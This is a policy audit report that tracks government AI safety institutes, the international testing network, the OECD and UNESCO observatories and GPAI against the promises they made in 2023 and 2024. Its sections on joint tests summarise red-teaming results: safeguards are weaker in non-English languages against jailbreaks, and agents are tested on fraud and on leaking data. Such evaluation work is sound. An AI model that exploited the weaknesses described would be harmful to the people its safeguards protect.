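The Next Web reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by spring 2026, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supply a version with weaker safeguards so that testers can find out how the model could help someone build a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the AI Action Plan. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in spring 2026. Any of the five can withdraw at any time, and the centre has no power to delay a release.

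Only a small part of this testing has reached the public. The best-known reports concern Chinese models, including two on DeepSeek, from September 2025 and May 2026. The centre has also written guides for other testers. It asked for comments on a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which covers how to make test results valid and repeatable. Another NIST guide sets out a statistical method for stating how uncertain a model's score is and applies it to the results of 22 models on three common benchmarks.

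### April to June 2026

In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, had given up valuable stock and moved across the country to take the job. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall, an adviser at the Commerce Department, took over.

In May the department removed the section of its website on the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. Nothing suggests that the agreements ended, so the deletion, like Anthropic's removal of the White House commitments from its website, doesn't count as a lapse. But an auditor who relied on live pages would have found agreements with two companies instead of five.

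The change in June was more serious. On 2 June President Trump signed an order directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the centre. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, cited reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He asked the White House to let it publish "to the extent possible" and said its work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

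That month the Commerce Department also used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. The centre, which is part of the department, seems to have tested the model days earlier. Transformer reported that the decision resulted from a contest between the president's advisers and that the test results had little influence on it.

### What has changed since July

The centre published again within weeks of the reported order. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July, nine days after testing ended. The testers judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at its release in June, and about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. Z.ai never published the safety framework it had promised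 in Seoul, so the public learned more about this model's risks from a foreign government laboratory than from Z.ai's Seoul pledge.

The publication shows that either the June order didn't cover Chinese models or somebody relaxed it. The first seems more likely, since the administration's own plan asks for reports on Chinese competitors.

*Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Officials said Fall's appointment had been interim from the start and that they expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the centre still had no permanent director.

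It also got its third name, because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported on 8 November that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the White House will soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it attention and money. Neither has visibly happened yet.

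The White House completed a separate testing framework in August but didn't release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A nonprofit sued for the documents and reached an agreement in September. But in November the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Transformer had reported that the centre would have a "crucial" role in the new testing standards, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

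Two pieces of work have appeared since October. The first is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful ends, which the centre developed with Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 models on it. They answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. The partnership dates from February 2025 and took 20 months to produce its first benchmark, so an audit after one year would have found only an announcement.

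The second is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with a task, which is open for comment until 22 February. It came out on 24 November, sixteen days after the Associated Press reported that the centre no longer published its research. That report was right about test results, since no assessment of a model is known after July, but wrong to include all the centre's research.

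### The British institute

Britain's institute grew out of a government taskforce that had £100 million of initial funding. The institute has given its budget as £66 million a year, or about $86 million at 1.30 dollars to the pound. Two comparisons with American funding give similar figures. The Associated Press puts the American centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies about $80 million. Transformer puts British funding at almost six times the American $15 million, which implies a little under $90 million.

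The institute has said that it employs more than 100 technical staff. Transformer reports that it has more than three times as many people as the American centre, which would mean over 120 if the centre has about 40. The two statements are consistent, but neither is an audited headcount.

The British institute has published more of its test results than the American centre. In May 2024 it released results for five unnamed models, along with free software for other testers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 draws on tests of more than 30 models. That total isn't comparable with the 40 American evaluations, since one model can go through several evaluations.

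The institute also gives out money, which the American centre hardly does. Its Alignment Project has £27 million, which averages £450,000 per grantee if all of it goes to the 60 grantees. Partners such as OpenAI pay for part of the project, so an auditor shouldn't add the £27 million to the institute's own budget or subtract it from that budget.

The most useful evidence about the British institute's testing comes from the companies. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the institute found. Companies usually publish such reports when they release a model, so the testers must have had access earlier. The reports are better evidence than the institute's own account of its work because a company has little reason to invent a flaw in its own product.

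### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The two governments made few promises with a number or a date. These are the ones that an auditor can check:

| Promise | Made | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American institute to produce guides and benchmarks and test models | November 2023 | Delivered |
| Companies to let governments test models before release | November 2023 | Partly delivered |
| Britain to keep its institute's 2024–25 funding level each year until 2030, if the need continues | November 2023 | Undetermined, not yet due |
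| British institute to open a San Francisco office in summer 2024 | May 2024 | Undetermined |
| Britain to give £8.5 million in grants for research on AI's risks to society | May 2024 | Undetermined |
| OpenAI and Anthropic to give the American institute access before and after release | August 2024 | Delivered, as far as outsiders can tell |

The institutes were slow to get access to models before release. Leading companies accepted the idea at Bletchley Park, but according to press reports in April 2024, most were still withholding access. By the end of that year the two institutes had published joint results on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. The promise is still only partly kept, because access is voluntary and Google, Microsoft and xAI did not reach agreements with the American centre until two and a half years after the summit.

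The San Francisco office should be the simplest item in the table. The British government announced in May 2024 that the office would open that summer and hire a team of technical staff. To confirm that it opened, an auditor would look for an address, rent in the accounts of the ministry that runs the institute, or staff who work in the city. Transformer's comparison covers the institute's money, staff and links to government but doesn't mention an office in California. If the office opened in autumn 2024, the promise would still count as delivered for most purposes, with a note that it was late.

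The first round of grants offered £4 million of the £8.5 million promised in 2024. To check the rest, an auditor would have to add up the awards. Grants from the later Alignment Project shouldn't count, because that project funds research on controlling AI systems and the 2024 promise concerned AI's effects on society.

### What survived the new names

The test set out earlier for a renamed body is whether its staff, budget and mandate carried over. The American centre meets the budget part of this test, since Congress gave it $10 million both before and after the 2025 change. Its work carried over too, since its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued and Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning models at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety in mid-2026.

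The mandate changed more. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced a "pro-innovation, pro-science" centre. The current task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still begins with guides and voluntary testing agreements, but it also includes finding hidden weaknesses in foreign systems and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The centre has kept its original work and taken on new tasks, some of which have little to do with safety.

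On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its institute and narrowed its work. It said the institute would concentrate on security and crime and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The 2023 plan had included harms to society, so the institute is still active but its commitment to study those harms has been weakened.

Both institutes continued under new names. An auditor who counted the renamings as closures would wrongly record two of the field's best-known initiatives as having ended, which would badly distort any decay rate based on so few cases.

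A new name can also cause a simpler error. The centre's 2026 guide on benchmarks is numbered in the "NIST AI" series, while the November draft is in a different series and has "SI" in its title. A search for the centre's old name, or for "AI" in titles, would miss the newest document and make the centre look inactive. The auditor should search for all three names and both terms.

### How to audit work that nobody publishes

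Two people who knew the centre's work told Transformer in mid-2026 that it was still testing models and doing research as before. If they are right, an auditor who counted only published evaluations would have wrongly concluded that testing had collapsed. An auditor could also make the opposite mistake, since a body can publish old work for months after its testers have left.

Other evidence can fill part of the gap, though it doesn't reveal what the tests found. Budget documents show whether posts exist. Companies can confirm that they still submit models, and a partner such as Scale can describe a joint project. Officials can answer questions in Congress, as the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, did in July when he told Obernolte that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources".

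In 2023 the American government promised that the institute would test models and write guides, but not that it would publish every result. Some findings, such as a working route to a biological weapon, ought to stay secret. The restriction of June 2026 therefore doesn't break the original promise, but it removes most of the promise's value to outsiders, who can no longer compare a company's claims about its model with the government's. An audit should therefore list publication separately from whether the centre works.

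### Influence

Both institutes lack legal power over companies, so their influence depends on who listens to them. The British institute is closer to its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and its interim director, appointed in September 2025, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre. The American institute had four heads in 2026, including Burns and the current acting head, assuming someone ran it before April.

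The safety reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit none of their listed vulnerabilities to the American centre. This is probably partly because the British institute has several times as many people. Secrecy may be another reason, since the centre concentrates on threats to national security, and a company might leave such findings out of a public report by choice or at the government's request. The credits therefore measure the British institute's influence quite well but could understate the American centre's.

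More money wouldn't necessarily close the gap. The centre tested a model that the government was about to block, and by Transformer's account the results made little difference. Twice as many testers would have produced a better report, but the same advisers would have disregarded it. Putting the centre into law would help more, because it would be harder for a president to sideline. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that the House bill would let the centre do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better".

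### Audit entry

| | American institute (now CAISSI) | British institute (now AI Security Institute) |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | November 2023 | November 2023 |
| Promised | Guides, benchmarks and tests of advanced models | Tests of advanced models, safety research, sharing of information |
| Staff | Probably a few dozen, no permanent director | More than 100 technical staff, by its own account |
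| Money | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026 | £66 million a year, by its own account |
| Outputs | More than 40 evaluations by spring 2026, five testing agreements, guides | Tests of more than 30 models by December 2025, free testing software, grants, vulnerabilities credited in company reports |
| Status | Active. Publication of model tests: restricted since June 2026, according to press reports | Active. Work on bias and similar harms: weakened |
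| Lapse | None for the body | None for the body, 14 February 2025 for the narrower remit |

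## The international network of institutes

The British and American institutes belong to a ten-member international network of similar bodies. The network has no staff or budget of its own, so an auditor has to look at what the members promised and produced together.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

Ten countries and the European Union announced the idea of a network on 21 May 2024, the day that sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Their *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government, expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" and listed possible steps, such as sharing information about models and building tests together. It gave no date, budget or list of members, so an auditor could check only whether a network was formed.

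It did so six months later, on 20 and 21 November 2024, in San Francisco. Kenya had joined by then. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not become members in their own right.

In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. It qualified all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The U.S. Department of Commerce added more specific promises in a fact sheet.

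| Promise of November 2024 | What followed by December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Advance and share research on AI's risks and capabilities | A research agenda on AI-generated content in July 2025 | Partly delivered |
| Work towards common ways of testing models, perhaps with joint tests | Three joint tests, the last in July 2025 | Delivered |
| Develop shared approaches, such as to interpreting tests | A guide in July 2026 that leaves out interpretation | Partly delivered |
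| Involve countries in all regions and at all levels of development | Kenya took part in two tests, but no new member has joined | Partly delivered |
| Over $11 million for research on synthetic (AI-generated) content | Six pledges, with little evidence of spending | Undetermined |
| American institute to be the first chair | Britain took over coordination in December 2025 | Delivered |
| Build a shared scientific basis for risk assessments | Six agreed principles at the launch | Undetermined |

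The members said only that they "plan" to work in the four areas, and they set no deadlines. Almost any joint activity would therefore count as partial delivery, and an auditor could rarely record a missed deadline.

### The $11 million

The money is the most specific promise. Six donors pledged it, and none of them paid it into a common fund.

| Donor | Pledge | Purpose | Evidence of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
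| USAID, the American aid agency | $3.8 million in one fiscal year | Safe AI in partner countries, including some work on synthetic content | Agency closed in 2025 |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million | Academic work on the network's research agenda | Undetermined |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years | Research through its AI safety institute | Not yet due in full |
| Australia | $1.42 million a year | Research by CSIRO, its national science agency | Undetermined |
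| AI Safety Fund | $1 million | Safeguards for AI models | No listed grant mentions the subject |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 | The research agenda | Undetermined |

These pledges add up to $11.27 million counting one year each for South Korea and Australia, or $16.67 million with all four Korean years. The headline figure therefore understated South Korea's contribution, and it overstated USAID's, because USAID meant its $3.8 million for a much wider purpose.

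The American government closed USAID before that fiscal year ended, so much of its share probably never reached researchers. The AI Safety Fund asked for proposals on synthetic content. None of the 11 projects that the Frontier Model Forum announced from that round has a title that mentions it, though a project on AI agents might still touch on it. Without these two donors, the first-year total falls to $6.47 million. To find out how much of that was spent, an auditor would need grant lists from the two foundations and project accounts from the Korean and Australian agencies.

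### Three joint tests

The members ran their first joint test just before the launch, to see whether separate teams would get the same result from the same model. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. On a set of school maths problems, Singapore first measured 89.9% accuracy and the United States 96.4%. The teams compared their code and transcripts and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. After the correction, Singapore's figure was 96.2%.

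On a reading test, Britain measured Llama's score as 73.3 out of 100, Singapore 77.5 and the United States 82.7. The gap arose because the American team had spent longer on its instructions to the model, not because of a bug. The network's members knew that the maths and reading tests were too easy to show anything new about Llama. But a government that relies on another country's test score needs to know that careful teams can differ by nine points.

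The second exercise, in February 2025, looked at safeguards in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated 699 English prompts into nine other languages, producing over 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran the models, and people at each institute judged the answers in the languages they knew. Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by no more than about 10% to 15%, and were weakest against jailbreaks. In Kiswahili, Cantonese and some other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

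Most of these results come from a single run with few annotators. Vij and colleagues also do not say which results came from which of the two models, so a buyer cannot use the report to choose the safer one. Britain led a separate strand on cybersecurity.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, was the largest. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, on fraud and on leaks of sensitive information. Their datasets contain 158 distinct tasks, or roughly 1,500 after translation into eight languages. In one task, the agent is asked to post some tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contains a password.

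According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English. One agent's best result in any language was about 57%, and the other's was about 35%. The rate reached 60% to 70% for a few combinations of agent and risk, while the highest rate in the earlier exercise on chat was about 99%. UK AISI warns that the two exercises used different models and topics. The pass rate also reflects competence as well as safety, because an agent failed if it did something harmful, refused a harmless task or couldn't work the tools. The roughly 60% of English tasks that the agents failed therefore did not all involve dangerous behaviour.

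Two AI judges also scored the agents and disagreed with the human annotators on 23% and 28% of tasks, usually by being too lenient. In the cybersecurity strand, which Britain led, the agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may understate what they can do.

### Who did the work

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) codes each member's role in the three exercises from the published reports. Singapore and Britain led all or part of each exercise. The United States led the first with them, commented on the cybersecurity analysis in the second, and was absent from the third while still chairing the network.

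Neither Kenya nor Canada is recorded as running a model in any exercise. Both translated, annotated and analysed. For the third exercise, Kenya also wrote ten new tasks on phishing, impersonation and other fraud, which Singapore ran on its own platform. Kenyan officials therefore brought local risks into an international test but may not be able to repeat the test themselves. Adan and colleagues point out that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other participants' and do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles.

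The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, languages whose speakers had little or no control over the scoring tools. India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers live, is not a member of the network.

Adan and colleagues found no later joint testing exercise up to October 2026. The members published three in nine months and then none in the next fifteen. The full reports that appeared in January 2026 describe work from 2025. Joint testing therefore looks dormant under the twelve-month rule, although the network does not. This dormancy isn't a lapse, because the mission statement said only that the work "may include" joint tests.

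### Meetings and the first guide

The members have met about twice a year, mostly alongside large AI research conferences. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists representatives of nine members, all except Kenya, at the July 2025 meeting in Vancouver. Australia and Canada led the research agenda on AI-generated content released there. The American institute hosted the next meeting, in San Diego in December 2025.

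That meeting led to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which lists eight points of agreement and five open questions. The members agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their aims before they test, report uncertainty, and consider different languages. They had not settled whether a test should be based on a risk model, a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm. That is a large gap, because at the launch they had promised a shared basis for risk assessments.

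Britain said it would turn the list into more detailed guidance later in 2026, and the members finished the guide in time for their July meeting in Seoul. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can grade. It explains how to choose a test, get a model's best performance and find errors in the code. It also tells evaluators to check a sample of the automated grading against human judgement, which the joint tests had shown to be necessary.

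The guide doesn't cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, or studies of how much a model helps its users. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, the one example of shared guidance that the members named in 2024. Much of it builds on the American institute's draft guide on benchmarks, so an auditor can't easily tell how much the network added. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) emphasizes agents among the subjects to cover next, a year after the members tested agents.

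### The name without "safety"

In San Diego, the members renamed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became Network Coordinator. MLex reported the renaming in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

The official explanation for the new focus is practical. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it reflects the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, an article from a civil-society project, likewise describes the change as a move towards rigorous and comparable testing. The history gives this reading some support, since the British and American institutes had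 already dropped "safety" from their names and the members had cared more about methods than about results in all three exercises.

The other reading is that the members narrowed the mission. The American government's account of the network fits this reading. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says American participation aims for practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and never mentions safety. Shortly before the network's launch, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggested that members seek agreement on company safety frameworks. The members' first guide instead mostly concerns what models can do.

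The narrower reading better fits the record since December 2025. Two of the three joint tests under the old name examined safeguards or harmful behaviour, and nothing comparable has followed. The network is still active, so the change of name is not a lapse, but the commitment to research on AI's risks counts as weakened from December 2025. A stricter auditor might wait for a written withdrawal before recording this, since nobody has publicly retracted the 2024 mission statement.

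### The smaller members and India

The dates and sums below come partly from the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a survey from autumn 2024. The sums are what governments set aside, not what they spent.

| Body | Announced | First sign of staff | Money | One public output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | November 2025 | By February 2025, in other bodies | A$29.9 million | Research agenda on AI-generated content, with Canada | Department: active. Institute: undetermined |
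| Canada | April 2024 | By February 2025 | C$50 million over five years | 2026 post on what evaluators should disclose | Active |
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | May 2024 | €46.5 million to set up | Cybersecurity tests of agents, July 2025 | Active |
| France | January 2025, after an evaluation centre in 2024 | July 2024, at the centre | Unclear | 2026 post on testing with few resources | Active |
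| Japan | By February 2024 | February 2024 | Unclear | Translated prompts for the second joint test | Active |
| Kenya | By November 2024 | By February 2025 | Unclear | Ten fraud tasks for the third joint test | Active |
| Singapore | 2024, from a centre founded in 2022 | June 2022, at the centre | S$50 million in 2022 | Report on a 2026 red-teaming challenge | Active |
| South Korea | 2024 | By February 2025 | $1.8 million a year for synthetic content, otherwise unclear | Extra runs with changed settings in the third joint test | Active |
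| India (not a member) | January 2025 | Undetermined | Unclear | None with the network | Undetermined |

Where a government has published no headcount, the lists of contributors to the joint tests give some evidence about its staff. The second report lists 46 people and the third lists 70. The same four people from Kenya appear in both, which suggests a small but stable team. Adan and colleagues describe that team as permanent, with a mandate of several years but no documented computing power of its own.

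Contributor lists can also mislead. Australia had the most contributors to the third exercise, 14, four months before its government announced an institute. Its department had drawn on CSIRO, a university and private groups. An auditor who took the list as proof of a staffed institute would have dated the institute at least half a year too early.

More than 100 days after its launch, the EU's AI Office had neither a head of AI safety nor a chief scientist, according to the Centre for Future Generations. No one from the office is credited in the network's second joint testing exercise. By July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), it was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. An audit in autumn 2024 could easily have judged the office a failure before it was ready to do this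 work.

India belongs in the table because its government announced an institute and hosted the February 2026 summit where the network planned to meet. The evidence here is insufficient to tell whether the institute has its own staff.

### Auditing a network apart from its members

An auditor can separate the network's outputs from its members' by counting only work that at least two members did together and published under the network's name. That rule includes the joint tests and the guide, and excludes the American reports on Chinese models. It also avoids counting Singapore's test runs twice, once for Singapore and once for the network. Some of the joint work clearly needed cooperation, since the three teams found the error in the maths scores only by comparing their work.

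Staff and money can't be separated in this way. The people who wrote the guide work for member governments. If Singapore or Britain cut its institute's budget, the network would lose most of its testing capacity without any decision of its own. The network is therefore a separate case when calculating a decay rate, but not an independent one.

The network's end would also be hard to date, because it has no office or employees and its members could simply stop meeting. UK AISI describes Britain's coordinating role as one for 2026, so the first thing to check in 2027 is whether Britain or another member is coordinating the network.

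### Audit entry

| | International network of institutes |
|---|---|
| Announced | 21 May 2024 as an intention, launched 20–21 November 2024 |
| Promised | Joint work on research, testing, guidance and inclusion, and over $11 million for research on synthetic content |
| Staff | None of its own, 70 contributors credited in the third joint test |
| Money | No budget, $11.27 million pledged by six donors for the first year, spending mostly unknown |
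| Outputs | Three joint tests, a research agenda, a list of agreed practices, one guide |
| Status | Active. Research on AI's risks: weakened. Synthetic-content money: undetermined |
| Lapse | None for the network, December 2025 for the narrower mission |

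## AI observatories and the Global Partnership on AI

An observatory promises to collect information and keep publishing it. Like the international network of institutes, it may never have a clear end date, because keeping a website online costs almost nothing. If the editors stop working, the site stays up but its information becomes outdated. An auditor therefore learns more from the dates on the pages than from whether the observatory still exists.

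### The OECD's observatory

The OECD opened its AI Policy Observatory in February 2020 to help governments apply the AI principles it had adopted the year before. According to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI policy observatory and announces co-operation with EU*, it offered research, data and a database of countries' AI policies. Officials in each country, called national contact points, submit entries, and OECD analysts edit them. The OECD funds the observatory through its general AI programme, so an outsider can't easily tell how much it costs or how many people run it.

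The database has grown steadily:

| Date | Entries | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 814 | 61 countries and the EU |
| March 2025 | Over 1,000 | 69 countries and territories, and the EU |
| After the July 2025 redesign | Over 1,300 | More than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations |

Susan Aaronson found gaps and errors in the OECD's database of AI programmes when she checked all 814 entries for *Building Trust in AI* (2023), a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI. About 30 entries were blank and four were duplicates, which left 780. Governments claimed to have evaluated 48 of these programmes, but Aaronson found only four evaluations. Of the other 44 claims, 27 had no link to an evaluation and three linked to error pages. Some entries were also wrong or out of date when she compared them with national websites. OECD staff replied that contact points may not hear about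 everything their governments do, and that many programmes were too young to evaluate.

The OECD replaced the database in July 2025 with a Policy Navigator that shows the date of each entry's last update, so anyone can now measure how current the entries are.

### A freshness test

An auditor could run the test in four steps:

1. Number all the entries and draw 30 at random, publishing the list so that others can check it.
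2. Note when the OECD last updated each one, and work out its age on the day of the audit.
3. Report the median age and the share of entries older than twelve months. The median is better than the average because a few abandoned pages can't distort it.
4. Read each entry and note the latest event that it describes.

If half the entries in a sample of 30 are over a year old, the true share could be about 18 percentage points higher or lower. With a sample of 100, the margin would be about 10 points.

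Six examples show how entries are counted: the OECD's *AI National Policy* (2025) for Chile, *The National AI Policy* (2025) for Rwanda, *AI Action Plan* (2026) for Germany, *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025), the database's entry about itself.

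| Entry | Last update | Age on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 25 December 2025 | 345 days |
| Rwanda | 25 December 2025 | 345 days |
| The Navigator itself | 25 December 2025 | 345 days |
| UNESCO Recommendation | 17 May 2026 | 202 days |
| Germany | 3 June 2026 | 185 days |
| Cambodia | 6 July 2026 | 152 days |

The median is 274 days, and none of the six entries is more than a year old. But they are not a random sample, and six is too few to represent the full set of over 1,300.

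The dates are also doubtful. Three of the six entries have the same update date, Christmas Day, which suggests that the OECD changed many entries at once. Using the dates those three were added instead raises the median to 330 days.

Chile's entry shows why the fourth step matters. It describes the government as still planning to launch its AI policy "in early 2021", so the text probably dates from 2020. According to Marca Chile (2024), the country's promotion agency, Chile presented an action plan for AI in May 2024. The entry's stamp is less than a year old, though its content is about six years old. The Navigator's entry about itself has "To be determined" in place of an overview.

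Other pages are current. The OECD's *AI initiatives from Germany* includes a project that released its tools in April 2026, and its *AI initiatives from Egypt* lists three documents from 2026. New entries seem to arrive regularly while some old ones go unread, so an auditor who looked only at the newest would miss the problem.

Finding missing entries requires a separate check against an outside list. The OECD has published a table of African AI strategies as of April 2026, which lists Kenya's as adopted in 2025. A saved copy of the OECD's *Trends and data in Kenya* shows no initiatives, though the page may not have finished loading. The table needs checking too, since it lists Lesotho both as having a strategy and as still writing one. Oxera (2026), a consultancy that maps European AI policies using the OECD's data, added ten policies to its latest edition. Seven were new to the OECD database,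 and Oxera seems to have found the other three elsewhere.

### UNESCO's observatory

UNESCO launched its Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory in February 2024 at a forum in Slovenia. According to Queen Mary University of London, UNESCO developed it with the Alan Turing Institute and the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The observatory's main promise was to publish the results of UNESCO's readiness assessments, which examine how well prepared a country is to use AI ethically. The first four results came from Chile, Senegal, Brazil and Morocco.

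ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024) lists the observatory under UNESCO's social and human sciences sector but gives no budget or headcount. The European Commission's €4 million agreement with UNESCO pays for help to the least developed countries with their AI laws, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, EU Partner to Expedite Ethical Rule Implementation on Artificial Intelligence*, and not for the observatory.

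The AI readiness assessments have continued. Bangladesh's report, UNDP's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), came out in November 2025. India's followed at the New Delhi summit, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* summarises El Salvador's, which came out in mid-2026.

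The readiness reports show that UNESCO's assessors are working, but not that anyone keeps the observatory up to date, because governments and other UN bodies also publish the reports. An auditor could list every report from the past two years and record how many days each took to appear on the observatory's site.

In late 2024, the observatory also announced an open directory of civil-society groups that work on AI and a platform for UNESCO's expert networks, according to BABL AI's *Global AI Ethics Observatory Expands to Drive Inclusive Governance Frameworks Worldwide*. Their status is undetermined until someone checks whether they exist and have recent entries, which is easy to do.

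### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) grew out of a plan for an international panel on AI that Canada and France announced in December 2018. Its launch counted towards Canada's full marks for a 2019 summit promise, but GPAI only began work in June 2020. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, it had fifteen founding members, including the United States, India and the EU.

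GPAI's experts worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo, funded by their own governments, supported the groups. The OECD housed the secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France.

The partnership nearly ended with that agreement, which was due to expire in December 2023. Members tried to negotiate a replacement that year and failed, according to the concept note for the merger (GPAI, 2024), so they extended the old agreement to 30 June 2024 to allow more time. A working group offered two options, a secretariat outside the OECD or a joint partnership with it, and members chose the second in March. Their ministers had until 28 June to object to the final text, and silence counted as approval.

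In the note, the members also criticized the old arrangement, under which two "separate but overlapping" secretariats duplicated work and each member paid €54,000 towards GPAI's secretariat. Under the merger, OECD countries pay through the OECD's core budget, while members outside the OECD pay €20,000 a year.

GPAI and the OECD announced the result in New Delhi in July 2024. The OECD (2024) said that they were "joining forces". The Government of Slovenia's *GPAI and OECD promote international efforts for trustworthy AI* (2024) stated more plainly that GPAI "has merged" with the OECD.

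| | Before July 2024 | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Name | GPAI | GPAI, next to the OECD's logo |
| Secretariat | GPAI's own, housed at the OECD | The OECD's |
| Money | €54,000 per member | OECD core budget, plus €20,000 from each member outside the OECD |
| Experts | GPAI's own group | One group with the OECD's experts, over 500 people |
| Centres | Montreal, Paris, Tokyo | The same three |

GPAI now has 46 member countries and the EU. Most of its growth came on the day of the merger, when every OECD country became a member, so the growth is weak evidence of GPAI's appeal. Only Malta and Saudi Arabia have joined since.

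### How to code a merger

After a merger, a body's work may continue, or it may stop while its name stays in use. An absorbed body has lapsed only if its work has stopped, so an auditor has to identify which work belonged to it before the merger. Otherwise the auditor will count the host's existing work as evidence that the body survived.

GPAI shows how easily this can happen. Its summary of a ministers' meeting in February 2026 (GPAI, 2026) lists six projects, including the OECD's policy database, the reporting framework for the G7's code of conduct, and the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The OECD ran its database for four years before the merger, and the G7 asked the OECD to monitor the code. A fourth project, a policy toolkit for governments, is newer, but Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* credits it to the OECD. None of the six is about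 data governance, the future of work or commercialisation, three of the four subjects that GPAI's experts used to cover.

For a fairer test, before looking at the host's website, the auditor would list what only the absorbed body did or had, then look for dated evidence of each item since the merger. For GPAI, the list would include the three centres, the place it gave to countries outside the OECD, and its research subjects.

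- The centres survive. They reported to ministers in February 2026 on pilot projects and work with young people. They can speak in the Plenary, the main working body, but can't vote there, and projects outside the agreed programme get no money from the partnership.
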